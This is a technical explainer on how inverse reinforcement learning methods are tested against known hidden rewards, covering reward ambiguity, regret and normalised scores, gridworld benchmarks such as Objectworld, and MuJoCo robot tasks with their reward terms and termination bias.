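# Testing inverse reinforcement learning against a known, hidden reward

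## What a hidden-reward test measures

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A person writes the reward in advance as a function that assigns a number to each step, and the program finds the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers, from behaviour, a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out which reward a natural system is optimising.

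Anyone who proposes an IRL method has to show that the rewards it infers are right. A common way is to run a hidden-reward test, in which researchers write a reward, have a program act on it, and check whether the method can infer the reward from the actions alone.

### The setting and the five steps

The environment in such a test is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the notation of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), an MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution d₀ over starting states, a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s′).

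A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of the trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

g(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives one step later adds 1.8 to the return. Since both the policy and the environment may be random, researchers compare policies by their expected return, written G_R(π) for policy π under reward R. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

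An IRL method receives everything in this list, but with recorded behaviour in place of R. Some methods need the transition probabilities written out, while others only need to act in the environment and observe the result.

1. The tester writes a true reward as a program.
2. A demonstrator, usually a policy trained on that reward, acts in the environment, and the tester records its trajectories.
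3. The tester removes the reward and hands the learner the recordings and the bare environment.
4. The learner outputs an inferred reward.
5. The tester brings the true reward back and scores the inferred one against it.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) describe a typical hidden-reward test in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an expert on the true reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, and hid that reward from the methods under test. In their imitation benchmarks, they gave each method 50 demonstrations. They say the set-up simulates a user who wants a task done but would rather not engineer a reward by hand.

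The fifth step is impossible with a human demonstrator because people can't write out their preferences as a function. For tasks that involve other people, Gleave and colleagues doubt that users can even introspect on the reward. A task as simple as putting a peg in a hole has a reward so complicated that engineers usually have to learn it from data when the robot's only input is camera pixels. For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy for the true reward on a large body of human data and scoring other methods against it. But the proxy is itself an inferred reward, so its errors affect every score computed from it.

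A programmed reward avoids this difficulty, but it limits the test to rewards that somebody was able to program, and those belong to the tasks where IRL is needed least. The second step also makes the demonstrator maximise the reward almost perfectly, unless the tester builds in mistakes.

### Why the answer is never unique

Even with a perfect demonstrator and unlimited recordings, many different rewards can explain the demonstrator's behavior. The simplest is a reward that is zero everywhere, which gives every policy the same return and so makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also doesn't change which policies are optimal.

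The third source of ambiguity is less obvious. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. In the discounted return, these terms cancel in pairs, because each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. After T steps, this leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term goes to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

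The effect appears in a small world where the agent can go from state A to B or C, and from either to an end state E, where the episode stops. The discount factor is 0.9. The shaped column uses the potentials Φ(A) = 5, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = Φ(E) = 0. The last column is the true reward with one entry wrong.

| | True reward | Shaped reward | One entry wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
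| B to E | 2 | −8 | 2 |
| A to C | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| C to E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return by way of B | 1.8 | −3.2 | 1.8 |
| Return by way of C | 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Better route | B | B | C |

The shaped reward's entries differ from the true ones by 4.75 on average, and the step from B to E has gone from the highest reward in the table to the lowest. Yet both returns have dropped by exactly 5, the potential of the starting state, so the agent still goes through B. The reward in the last column is off by only 0.25 on average, but an agent following it takes the wrong route. Ranking the two candidates by their average cell-by-cell difference from the true reward would therefore put them in the wrong order.

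Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping and positive scaling preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the MDP. In a single known environment one does know more, so an even larger set of rewards fits. If the step from B to E paid 200 instead of 2, B would remain the better route, although neither shaping nor rescaling can turn one reward into the other. The error would affect the choice of route only if the environment changed. Suppose the move to B worked one time in ten and otherwise ended the episode with no reward. C would then be better under the true reward, with a return of 1 against an expected 0.18 for B, but B would still be better under the inflated reward.

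*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that leave optimal policies unchanged. It also explains in general terms why behaviour recorded across several tasks leaves less ambiguity about the reward than behaviour from one.

### The first tests

Ng and Russell encountered this problem at the outset and called it degeneracy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's review of their paper, explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one does not solve it, because this rules out the all-zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

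Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed policy, the one that separates it most sharply from its alternatives. In a world with finitely many states, their method maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. It subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute reward values, to favour simple rewards, and it caps the size of each reward value so that the gap cannot grow without limit. This is a linear programme, which can be solved efficiently. If λ exceeds a certain threshold, the solution is zero in every state, so a value just below that threshold is the natural choice. Ng and Russell described the criterion as a heuristic, and the reward behind the behaviour is not guaranteed to be the one with the widest gap.

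*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's open-source re-implementation of the paper, describes the three small problems with known rewards that the paper used to test its algorithms. The first was a five-by-five grid in which the agent starts at the lower left and heads for an absorbing square at the upper right. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The learner was given the policy and the transition probabilities and had to recover the reward. The second was the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives, and the learner built its candidate reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third turned the grid into a continuous square, with noisy moves of length 0.2 and a true reward of 1 in one corner region and 0 elsewhere. In this problem the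 learner was given only sampled trajectories, the most realistic of the three conditions.

Shaz-5 describes the results of the re-implementation in words: the grid reward was close to the true one, the mountain-car reward had the right structure, and the continuous grid gave "reasonable solutions". In worlds this small, a reader can compare pictures of the true and recovered rewards, but this no longer works when the state has dozens of dimensions.

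### The methods that recur

Later methods differ mainly in how they choose among the rewards that fit. Maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, turns the reward into a probability model of behaviour. When moves have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp R(τ), where R(τ) is its return. A trajectory with a return of 3 is thus e, or about 2.7, times as probable as one with a return of 2. When moves have random outcomes, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply this by the probability q(τ) that the environment itself contributes:

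p(τ) = q(τ) exp R(τ) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the basic version the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time spent on each kind of terrain. Training raises the weight of a feature that is more frequent in the demonstrations than in the model's own trajectories, lowers it in the opposite case, and stops when the two match. Among all models with matching features this one adds the fewest further assumptions about the behaviour. Doubling the reward does make a difference here, since it concentrates the probability on the best trajectories, but shaping remains invisible: among trajectories from one starting state it multiplies every exp R(τ) by the same factor, which Z cancels. The choice of code matters too. Snoswell and colleagues found that the published algorithms only approximate the quantities that the training needs, and that an exact computation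 improved the rewards learned.

Bayesian IRL represents the ambiguity by assigning a probability to each candidate reward. It starts from a prior probability for each candidate and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations if that reward were the true one. Gleave and colleagues describe the result as a posterior over reward functions. If two candidates make the demonstrations equally probable, however many there are, the ratio of their probabilities stays as the prior set it. A tester who wants a single reward must still derive one from the posterior, for instance by taking its mean.

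Adversarial methods train a policy against a discriminator D, a classifier that looks at a single step and estimates the probability that it came from the demonstrator rather than from the policy. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which alternates between training the discriminator on fresh samples from both sides and shifting the policy towards steps that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. (Ho and Ermon label D the other way round, high for the policy's steps, but the mechanism is the same.) GAIL produces a policy, but its final discriminator cannot serve as a reward, as Fu and colleagues point out. At the end of successful training, the two sides are indistinguishable, so D is 0.5 for every step, and a constant reward favours no action over any other.

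Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, aims at a reward that someone can reuse. It gives the discriminator a fixed form,

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Because the formula already includes the policy's action probability, D = 0.5 now means that exp f equals the demonstrator's action probabilities, not that the signal is flat. The second equation is the shaping formula again. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping and leave g as a clean reward. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, g also depends only on the state, and the states are linked closely enough through shared predecessors. The guarantee does not hold if g can also depend on the action.

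### Regret and normalised score

Since the entries of two rewards do not compare directly, most tests compare behaviour. The tester takes a policy π̂ that came out of the learning and measures its return under the true reward. Regret is the shortfall against the best possible policy π*:

regret(π̂) = G_R(π*) − G_R(π̂).

Regret is zero for an optimal policy and never negative. In some papers it is called expected value difference or inverse learning error. In the small world above, the reward with one wrong entry leads the agent to C, where it gets a true return of 1 instead of the possible 1.8, so the regret is 0.8. The shaped reward gives zero regret.

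Regret comes in the units of the true reward, so figures from different tasks do not compare, and it requires knowledge of the best policy, which is out of reach in large environments. The normalised score replaces the best policy with the demonstrator and adds a floor, the return of a policy that acts at random:

normalised score(π̂) = (G_R(π̂) − G_R(π_random)) / (G_R(π_demonstrator) − G_R(π_random)).

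Ho and Ermon plotted their results on this scale, where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run, Fu and colleagues report returns of −108.1 for random actions, 1537.9 for the TRPO expert and 1238.6 for AIRL. AIRL's score is therefore (1238.6 + 108.1) / (1537.9 + 108.1), or 0.82. Scores can also fall above 1 or below 0. On another robot, Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored above 1 because its return was 1839.8 and the expert's was 1811.2, which is possible because the expert was not optimal. Two older methods that Ho and Ermon ran on Ant scored below 0 because they did worse than random actions.

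GAIL's return on Ant was 1358.7, a score of 0.89. It beat AIRL on this measure without producing a reusable reward. Both algorithms were scored on policies they had trained during learning, in the same environment as the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that one can regard such an experiment as "testing on the training set".

There are theoretical reasons to expect a method to score well even when the reward it infers may be wrong. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm finds a policy whose return under the expert's unknown reward is close to the expert's own, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Ho and Ermon showed a stronger result for maximum entropy IRL with no limit or penalty on the rewards it may choose. Given the demonstrator's full policy, reinforcement learning on the inferred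 reward exactly reproduces the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator takes each action in each state. Two policies with the same frequencies have the same return under every reward function of states and actions, so in this ideal case the normalised score is 1 whichever reward the method picks from those that fit the demonstrator's policy.

Ho and Ermon concluded that someone who only wants imitation doesn't need to learn a reward. Fu and colleagues argue for learning one anyway because it can be optimised again in a new environment and may reveal an agent's goals. Measuring return in the environment where the demonstrations took place tests neither benefit, so some testers retrain in an altered environment. Others, including Gleave and colleagues, compute a distance between the learned and hidden rewards that ignores shaping and scale.

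## Small worlds that can be solved exactly

A method can score badly in a hidden-reward test because it inferred the wrong reward, or because the reinforcement learning that followed produced a weak policy from a good reward. To rule out the second cause, researchers usually start with tabular MDPs, which have so few states and actions that a computer can list them all in a table and calculate the best policy for any reward.

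Most of these small worlds are gridworlds, in which an agent moves between the cells of a square grid, as in Ng and Russell's first test. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used such a grid to model a car park. A robot has to work out from the cars' movements which cell is the exit, the only cell with a reward.

In a random tabular MDP, testers draw the next-state probabilities for every state and action at random instead of deriving them from a map, and they often draw the rewards at random too. They repeat the test on many such MDPs, so a result that holds across them does not depend on the layout of one grid.

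The calculation that finds the best policy is value iteration. It gives each state s a value V(s), starting from 0, and updates all the values again and again by the rule

V(s) ← R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Each sweep of value iteration updates every state's value to the reward in that state plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best action. A sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 a hundred sweeps reduce it to less than 0.003% of its initial size. Once the errors are small enough compared with the differences in value between actions, picking the highest-valued action in each state gives an exactly optimal policy.

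The tester solves the small world exactly for both the true reward and the inferred one. Any regret then comes from the inferred reward, except where actions tie. Under the all-zero reward, all actions tie in every state, so the regret depends on which action the program picks.

### Why the starting states matter

Even an exact calculation can fail to reveal a serious error in the inferred reward. For example, in a corridor of five cells, an agent can step left, step right or stay, and at each step it collects the reward of the cell it occupies. The true reward is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is 0.9. An IRL method might get cell 5 right but also put a reward of 1.1 in cell 1.

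Staying in cell 5 forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 under either reward. Staying in cell 1 forever is worth 11 under the inferred reward and 0 under the true one. Each step of travel multiplies these values by 0.9. Cell 3 is two steps from both ends, so an agent that follows the inferred reward goes left from there, because left is worth 8.91 and right is worth 8.1. From cell 4 it goes right, because right is worth 9 and left is worth 8.02.

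| Starting cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Inferred reward | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Best policy | right | right | right | right | stay | |
| Its true return | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9 | 10 | 8.19 |
| Policy for the inferred reward | stay | left | left | right | stay | |
| Its true return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 3.80 |

If episodes start in each cell equally often, the regret is 8.19 − 3.80 = 4.39, more than half of what the best policy earns. If they start only in cells 4 and 5, both policies average 9.5 and the regret is 0. With those two starting cells, the regret would stay at 0 until the false reward in cell 1 exceeded 1.23.

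Starting states affect the recordings in the same way. A demonstrator that starts only in cells 4 and 5 never enters the left part of the corridor, and its moves are optimal under the wrong reward too, so no number of recordings would expose the error. One recording of an optimal demonstrator going right from cell 3 would expose it. A tester should therefore score from every state, including those the demonstrations never reached. In a tabular world this takes almost no extra computation, since value iteration computes the value of every state anyway.

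Errors of this kind occur in rarely visited areas. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) compares pictures of true and inferred rewards on a ten-by-ten grid and notes that deep maximum entropy IRL tended to assign negative rewards to regions that the example trajectories seldom crossed. Shaping can change rewards without changing the optimal policy, so measuring how much harm these errors do requires calculating regret from starting points in those regions, not just comparing pictures.

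Some tabular studies avoid choosing starting states by reporting the inverse learning error, usually defined as the norm of V* − V^π̂. Here V* lists the true value of every state under the best policy, and V^π̂ lists the same values under the learned policy. In the corridor, the differences are 6.56, 7.29, 8.10, 0 and 0. Their sum is 21.95, five times the regret from uniform starts, while their Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) is 12.72. Published inverse learning errors are therefore comparable only if they use the same norm and, if that norm is a sum, the same number of states.

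### Objectworld

In the corridor, a learner can store a separate reward for each cell. Real tasks have too many states for that, so a learner has to express the reward in terms of the state's features and apply that reward function to states it has not seen. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced a gridworld called Objectworld to test this.

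Objectworld is an N × N grid with objects scattered at random, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay, and each action has a 30% chance of sending it in a different random direction. The true reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2. It is negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero everywhere else. The inner colours and all other outer colours are distractors.

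No weighted sum of the two conditions can reproduce the rule. The table shows one attempt, with a weight of −1 for colour 1 and 2 for colour 2, where the positive reward is 1 and the negative reward is −1.

| Within 3 cells of colour 1 | Within 2 cells of colour 2 | True reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | −1 | −1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 2 |
| no | no | 0 | 0 |

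The weighted sum is right in every row except the third, where it is badly wrong. An agent that follows it will seek out a colour 2 object with no colour 1 nearby and get no reward there. Setting the colour 2 weight to 0 fixes that row but makes the agent avoid the best cells on the map. Being near colour 2 is worth something only when colour 1 is also near, and a linear reward cannot express that dependence.

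Levine and colleagues designed GPIRL for such cases. It models the reward as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar rewards for cells with similar features, and it learns how much each feature should count towards similarity. On 32 × 32 grids, they gave each method between 4 and 128 example paths of eight steps. With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true one. Sixteen paths can visit at most 128 of the 1,024 cells, so the method had to generalise from the features. With 32 paths, it continued to do so as the number of colours grew from 2 to 12.

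Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more examples but still did worse than GPIRL, as did FIRL, an earlier method from the same group that builds logical combinations of features. FIRL assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so it explained the demonstrator's random moves with an overly complicated reward. The comparison also favoured GPIRL because Levine and colleagues drew the examples from the maximum entropy model, which GPIRL assumes. They acknowledge that they chose experiments that would be hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum entropy IRL to perform comparably when features in which the reward is linear are already known.

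### A deep method on the same grid

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum of features that maximum entropy IRL uses as its reward with a neural network. At each update, their algorithm solves the MDP for the current reward, compares how often the policy and the demonstrator visit each state, and passes the difference back through the network. The linear version compares features instead of state visits. On 32 × 32 Objectworlds, the network matched GPIRL but needed more demonstrations to do so.

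They also built a world that is harder for GPIRL. In Binaryworld every cell is red or blue at random, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the three-by-three block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell can turn the best kind of block into the worst, so a model that assigns similar rewards to similar features is inaccurate here. GPIRL's reward was too smooth and was inaccurate for unseen blocks, while the network closely reconstructed the pattern from 128 demonstrations. Each group's method did best on the world that group had designed, so a ranking from either world depends as much on the shape of the hidden reward as on the methods.

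Both papers report their scores only in plots. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) gives numerical scores for a 32 × 32 Objectworld with 50 objects, averaged over five training runs. In the table, "value difference" means regret.

| Method | Transition probabilities | Value difference | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse action-value iteration | given | 0.09 | 1.77 minutes |
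| Inverse Q-learning | not given | 1.47 | 21.06 minutes |
| Maximum entropy IRL | given | 11.58 | 8.08 hours |
| The same, one sweep of value iteration per update | given | 4.33 | 12.2 hours |

The top two methods come from the paper itself. Both assume a Boltzmann demonstrator, for which the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between the actions' values. If the demonstrator picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the first is worth log 4, or about 1.39, more. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action's value leaves linear equations for the immediate rewards. Maximum entropy IRL took eight hours because it must solve the whole MDP again at every update.

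Kalweit and colleagues say their method can recover the true reward in closed form. Their appendix, however, shows that the equations for a state with n actions have rank n − 1, so the data fix the differences between the actions but leave one constant per state free. This is the shaping ambiguity again, so the value difference of 0.09 shows only that the inferred reward leads to the right behaviour.

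The data were also unusually favourable. The methods in the table learned from 1.7 million transitions, over 300 for each pair of cell and action, and the action frequencies matched the Boltzmann model that the top two methods assume. The order changed with realistic amounts of data. The network of Wulfmeier and colleagues did well with 8 to 256 trajectories of eight steps, and the two new methods overtook it only with more. The new methods learn each cell separately, and 256 trajectories provide only two steps per cell. At 512 trajectories the network's regret rose markedly and varied widely between runs. Because this environment can be solved exactly, the rise has to come from the learning of the reward, whereas in a larger environment it could also come from poor policy training.

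### What the tester decides

These results depend heavily on the set-up, which can vary even between experiments that use Objectworld. One difference is the policy used to compute regret. Levine and colleagues scored deterministic policies, because random ones would have penalised methods that do not share the maximum entropy model. Kalweit and colleagues scored Boltzmann policies, which suit their own assumption. The two papers' value differences are therefore not comparable, even on grids of the same size.

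Grid size and the number of objects determine whether the difficult part of the rule, the dependence between the two colours, affects the reward anywhere on the map. Li and colleagues placed only two objects on their Objectworld and found that a learner with a linear reward was about as accurate as a nonlinear method. With two objects, a positive cell exists only if one object has outer colour 1, the other has outer colour 2, and they lie within five cells of each other. On any other two-object map, the dependence between the colours makes no difference to the reward. The linear learner may therefore have done well more because the map was sparse than because of its algorithm.

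The tester also chooses how much of the answer the features reveal. Levine and colleagues offered two versions. The continuous version gives the distance to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour, which is four numbers when there are two colours. The discrete version turns each distance into 32 yes-or-no features, one for each threshold from 1 to 32. "Within 3 cells of outer colour 1" is then already an input, and the learner only has to find and combine the right two of the 128 features. Maximum entropy IRL did worse with the continuous features, where it would have had to construct the thresholds itself.

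In a harder test, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the objects present in each cell, so it had to learn about distance as well. As demonstrations increased, its score approached that of the network with ready-made features. They point out that learned features can never outperform the ready-made ones in these worlds, because the tester computed the true reward from the ready-made ones.

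Results also depend on whether the learner knows the dynamics. Inverse action-value iteration received the transition probabilities and reached 0.09, while inverse Q-learning worked from samples and reached 1.47. Inverse Q-learning also had to estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities by counting, so the difference isn't due only to the unknown dynamics. The exact version of maximum entropy IRL by Snoswell and colleagues also needs every transition probability.

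It is best to test methods on a range of demonstration counts, since their ranking can reverse as the count changes, as it did for Kalweit and colleagues. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, used the smallest possible steps, with a learner that updates the reward after every observed action. Its accuracy rose as the observations accumulated.

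Testing on held-out maps shows whether the learner picked the right features. Suppose a green distractor happens to sit next to every useful pair of objects on the training map. A learner that rewards closeness to green will have little or no regret on that map, but it will fail when the tester rearranges the objects at random. Levine and colleagues scored each inferred reward on four additional random maps and repeated every test eight times.

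The clearest case came from their second environment, a simulated three-lane highway on which the true reward penalises driving at more than twice the speed of traffic near a police car. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the older methods on the training road, but far better on new roads. The older methods had learned rewards that relied on the wrong features but still worked on the training road. Testing a learned reward on a new map requires features that mean the same thing on every map. In the car park of Li and colleagues, each cell has its own feature, so a reward learned there only marks a location.

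Levine and colleagues published their MATLAB code and full result tables, so later testers can rerun the original conditions before changing any of them.

### Gridworlds in 2026

Researchers still test new methods on gridworlds. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a ten-by-ten Objectworld to test a method that must work out how many different rewards lie behind demonstrations from several demonstrators. The true rewards are weighted sums of features, such as a liking for red objects and a dislike of blue ones, so this version no longer tests nonlinear rewards. With two types of demonstrator, the method sorted all 20 trajectories correctly.

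With three types, the method found the right number of groups but assigned many trajectories to the wrong one. Katupilla and Lakshminath traced the errors to the map. None of the default grid's five objects was blue, so the "blue-lover" could only avoid red, and its behaviour overlapped with that of the third type. Only one of 20 further random maps contained all three colours that the rewards needed, and the sorting was no better on that map because the demonstrators' paths still overlapped. They conclude that a tester has to check whether the different rewards lead to different behaviour on each map.

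The paper's results for the rewards themselves are weaker than its sorting results suggest. In the two-type test, the true and inferred weights, scaled to length 1, were 1.355 apart on average, close to the 1.414 between vectors at right angles. The paper nevertheless describes the relevant weights as accurately recovered. Different weights can produce the same behaviour, so the distance does not prove that the inferred rewards were bad. Regret would have shown whether they were, but the paper does not report it.

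In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that carry the agent from one cell to another. Episodes start in a random cell and end in one corner. In the harder of their two tests, each demonstrator knows about only one portal, so none of them behaves optimally. The learner receives a limit on how far each demonstrator may be from optimal and keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the limits. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the learner's mean error over 20 random maps fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of maximum entropy IRL fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

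This error is regret with the two rewards swapped. Kim and colleagues measure how far the best policy under the true reward falls short of the maximum under the inferred reward. In the corridor, that policy averages 8.41 under the inferred reward and the maximum is 9.76, so the error is 1.35, compared with a regret of 4.39. A constant reward would have an error of 0, because every policy does equally well under it. The measure alone would not detect such empty rewards, so Kim and colleagues select, from the rewards that remain, one that separates the demonstrators most clearly from a poor baseline policy.

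Some small worlds have narrower purposes. The RiskyPath task isolates a single failure, some gridworlds have demonstrators that are biased by design, and the hand-written Path and Cliff rewards are used to compare measures of distance between rewards.

### What small worlds leave out

In a typical small world, the learner is given the relevant features and often knows every transition probability. The true reward is a short rule about those features, and neither the learner nor the tester has to explore to find a good policy. A method can depend on these conditions without its inventors noticing. The original form of maximum entropy IRL explicitly depends on them because it solves the MDP at every update, which took eight hours even for 1,024 cells. This approach doesn't work for a robot with a dozen joints, which has no table of states to solve.

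Outside tabular worlds, the tester also has to train the policies used for scoring, so the two causes of a bad score are again hard to separate. Kim and colleagues had this problem when they moved from the grid to a language model that learns to call arithmetic tools. They dropped their error measure, partly because an extra round of policy training could obscure it, and instead counted how often the learned model ranked a correct answer above one with a small mistake. Their method did this 70% of the time on average, and maximum entropy IRL did it 32% of the time. A constant reward would score 50%. The count needs no policy training, but it compares only the pairs of answers that the testers chose and does not measure how an agent trained on the reward would behave.

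## MuJoCo robot tasks and how the true reward leaks into them

Outside grid worlds, researchers usually test IRL on simulated robots learning to hop, walk or run. MuJoCo, a physics engine, calculates how a robot's jointed body moves when its motors apply forces. OpenAI included a set of MuJoCo tasks in its Gym library, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Five of the tasks recur in the literature, and in all of them the robot earns reward for moving forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running animal, and Humanoid has a human shape.

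MuJoCo robot tasks come with a reward already written, but it is difficult to hide completely. Most of the tasks end the episode when the robot falls, some observations display the score, and researchers often look at the true return when they choose settings. In each case, a method can score well by using information that did not come from the demonstrations.

### Hopper's reward, term by term

Hopper is a flat figure made of a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. At each step the policy sets the torque, or turning force, on three joints, each between −1 and 1. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page defines the reward for one step as

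reward = h + Δx/Δt − 0.001 (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²).

- The healthy bonus h is 1 while the robot is upright.
- The forward reward Δx/Δt is the distance that the torso moved to the right during the step, divided by the step's duration of 0.008 seconds.
- The control cost, computed from the three torques, discourages violent movements.

The robot counts as upright while its torso is more than 0.7 metres high and leans less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. The episode ends when the robot leaves that range or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first.

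The three terms differ greatly in size. Even with all torques at their limit, the control cost is 0.003 a step, or 3 points in a full episode. The bonus is worth up to 1,000 points. Gymnasium lists a return of 3,800 as the threshold for solving the task, and reaching it requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second. A robot that stands still for the whole episode gets about 1,000 points, more than a quarter of that threshold.

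The weights are conventions, and the tester can change them. For new robots, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends setting the control cost to 0 at first and raising it as needed. The reward also varies between versions of the same task. Until version 5, Hopper gave the healthy bonus even on the step in which the robot fell, which added one point per fall under the default settings. Ant's reward has a fourth term, a penalty for contact forces. The Farama Foundation warns that in Ant-v3 and earlier, these forces could always be 0 with newer releases of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. If so, the penalty is always 0 too, and no method could infer it.

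### Demonstrations and scores

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, used the standard set-up for these robots. They trained a demonstrator on the true reward with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the learner 11 of its trajectories. To make the task harder, they kept only every 20th step of each trajectory, as Ho and Ermon had done. With complete trajectories, behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions by supervised learning, already competes with GAIL.

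The score is the normalised return, usually of the co-trained policy, which the algorithm trains while learning the reward. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (2022) lists the two returns used to normalise scores for four of the robots, with the demonstrators of Orsini and colleagues as the experts.

| Task | Numbers observed per step | Torques | Random policy | Expert |
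|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −282 | 8,770 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 18 | 2,798 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1.6 | 4,118 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 123 | 5,637 |

On this scale, a Hopper that stands still scores (1,000 − 18) / (2,798 − 18), or 0.35. Scores also depend heavily on the demonstrator. Fu and colleagues' expert would score only 0.26 on Ant here, though that comparison is doubtful. Their random policy got −108.1 and the one used here got 123, so either the task or the random policy was different.

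Researchers still use these robots, often with recorded data, such as the public D4RL collection, in place of a live simulator. *Value from Observations* (2025) reports cumulative returns on D4RL tasks and plots each policy's return against the average return in the data it learned from, which shows how far the method improved on its data. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) mixes expert trajectories with random or mediocre ones for HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Both papers are about imitation, so their methods output a policy.

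Some variants alter the reward itself. Risk-sensitive versions of D4RL add a rare, heavy penalty, for example when HalfCheetah runs above a certain speed. The changed reward is a better hidden reward than the original because "faster is better" no longer describes it. Gymnasium also lets a tester change the weight of each reward term, for instance by setting Hopper's healthy bonus to 0. But the episode would still end when Hopper falls, and that alone can lead a learner to stay upright.

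### Termination bias

GAIL, AIRL and their successors train the policy on a reward computed from D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator. Three formulas for this reward are common. Since D lies between 0 and 1, −ln(1 − D) is always positive, ln D is always negative, and AIRL's ln D − ln(1 − D) can have either sign.

| Reward per step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Fall at step 50, D = 0.5 | 1,000 steps, D = 0.5 |
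|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 35 | 693 |
| ln D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 | −35 | −693 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | 0 | 0 |

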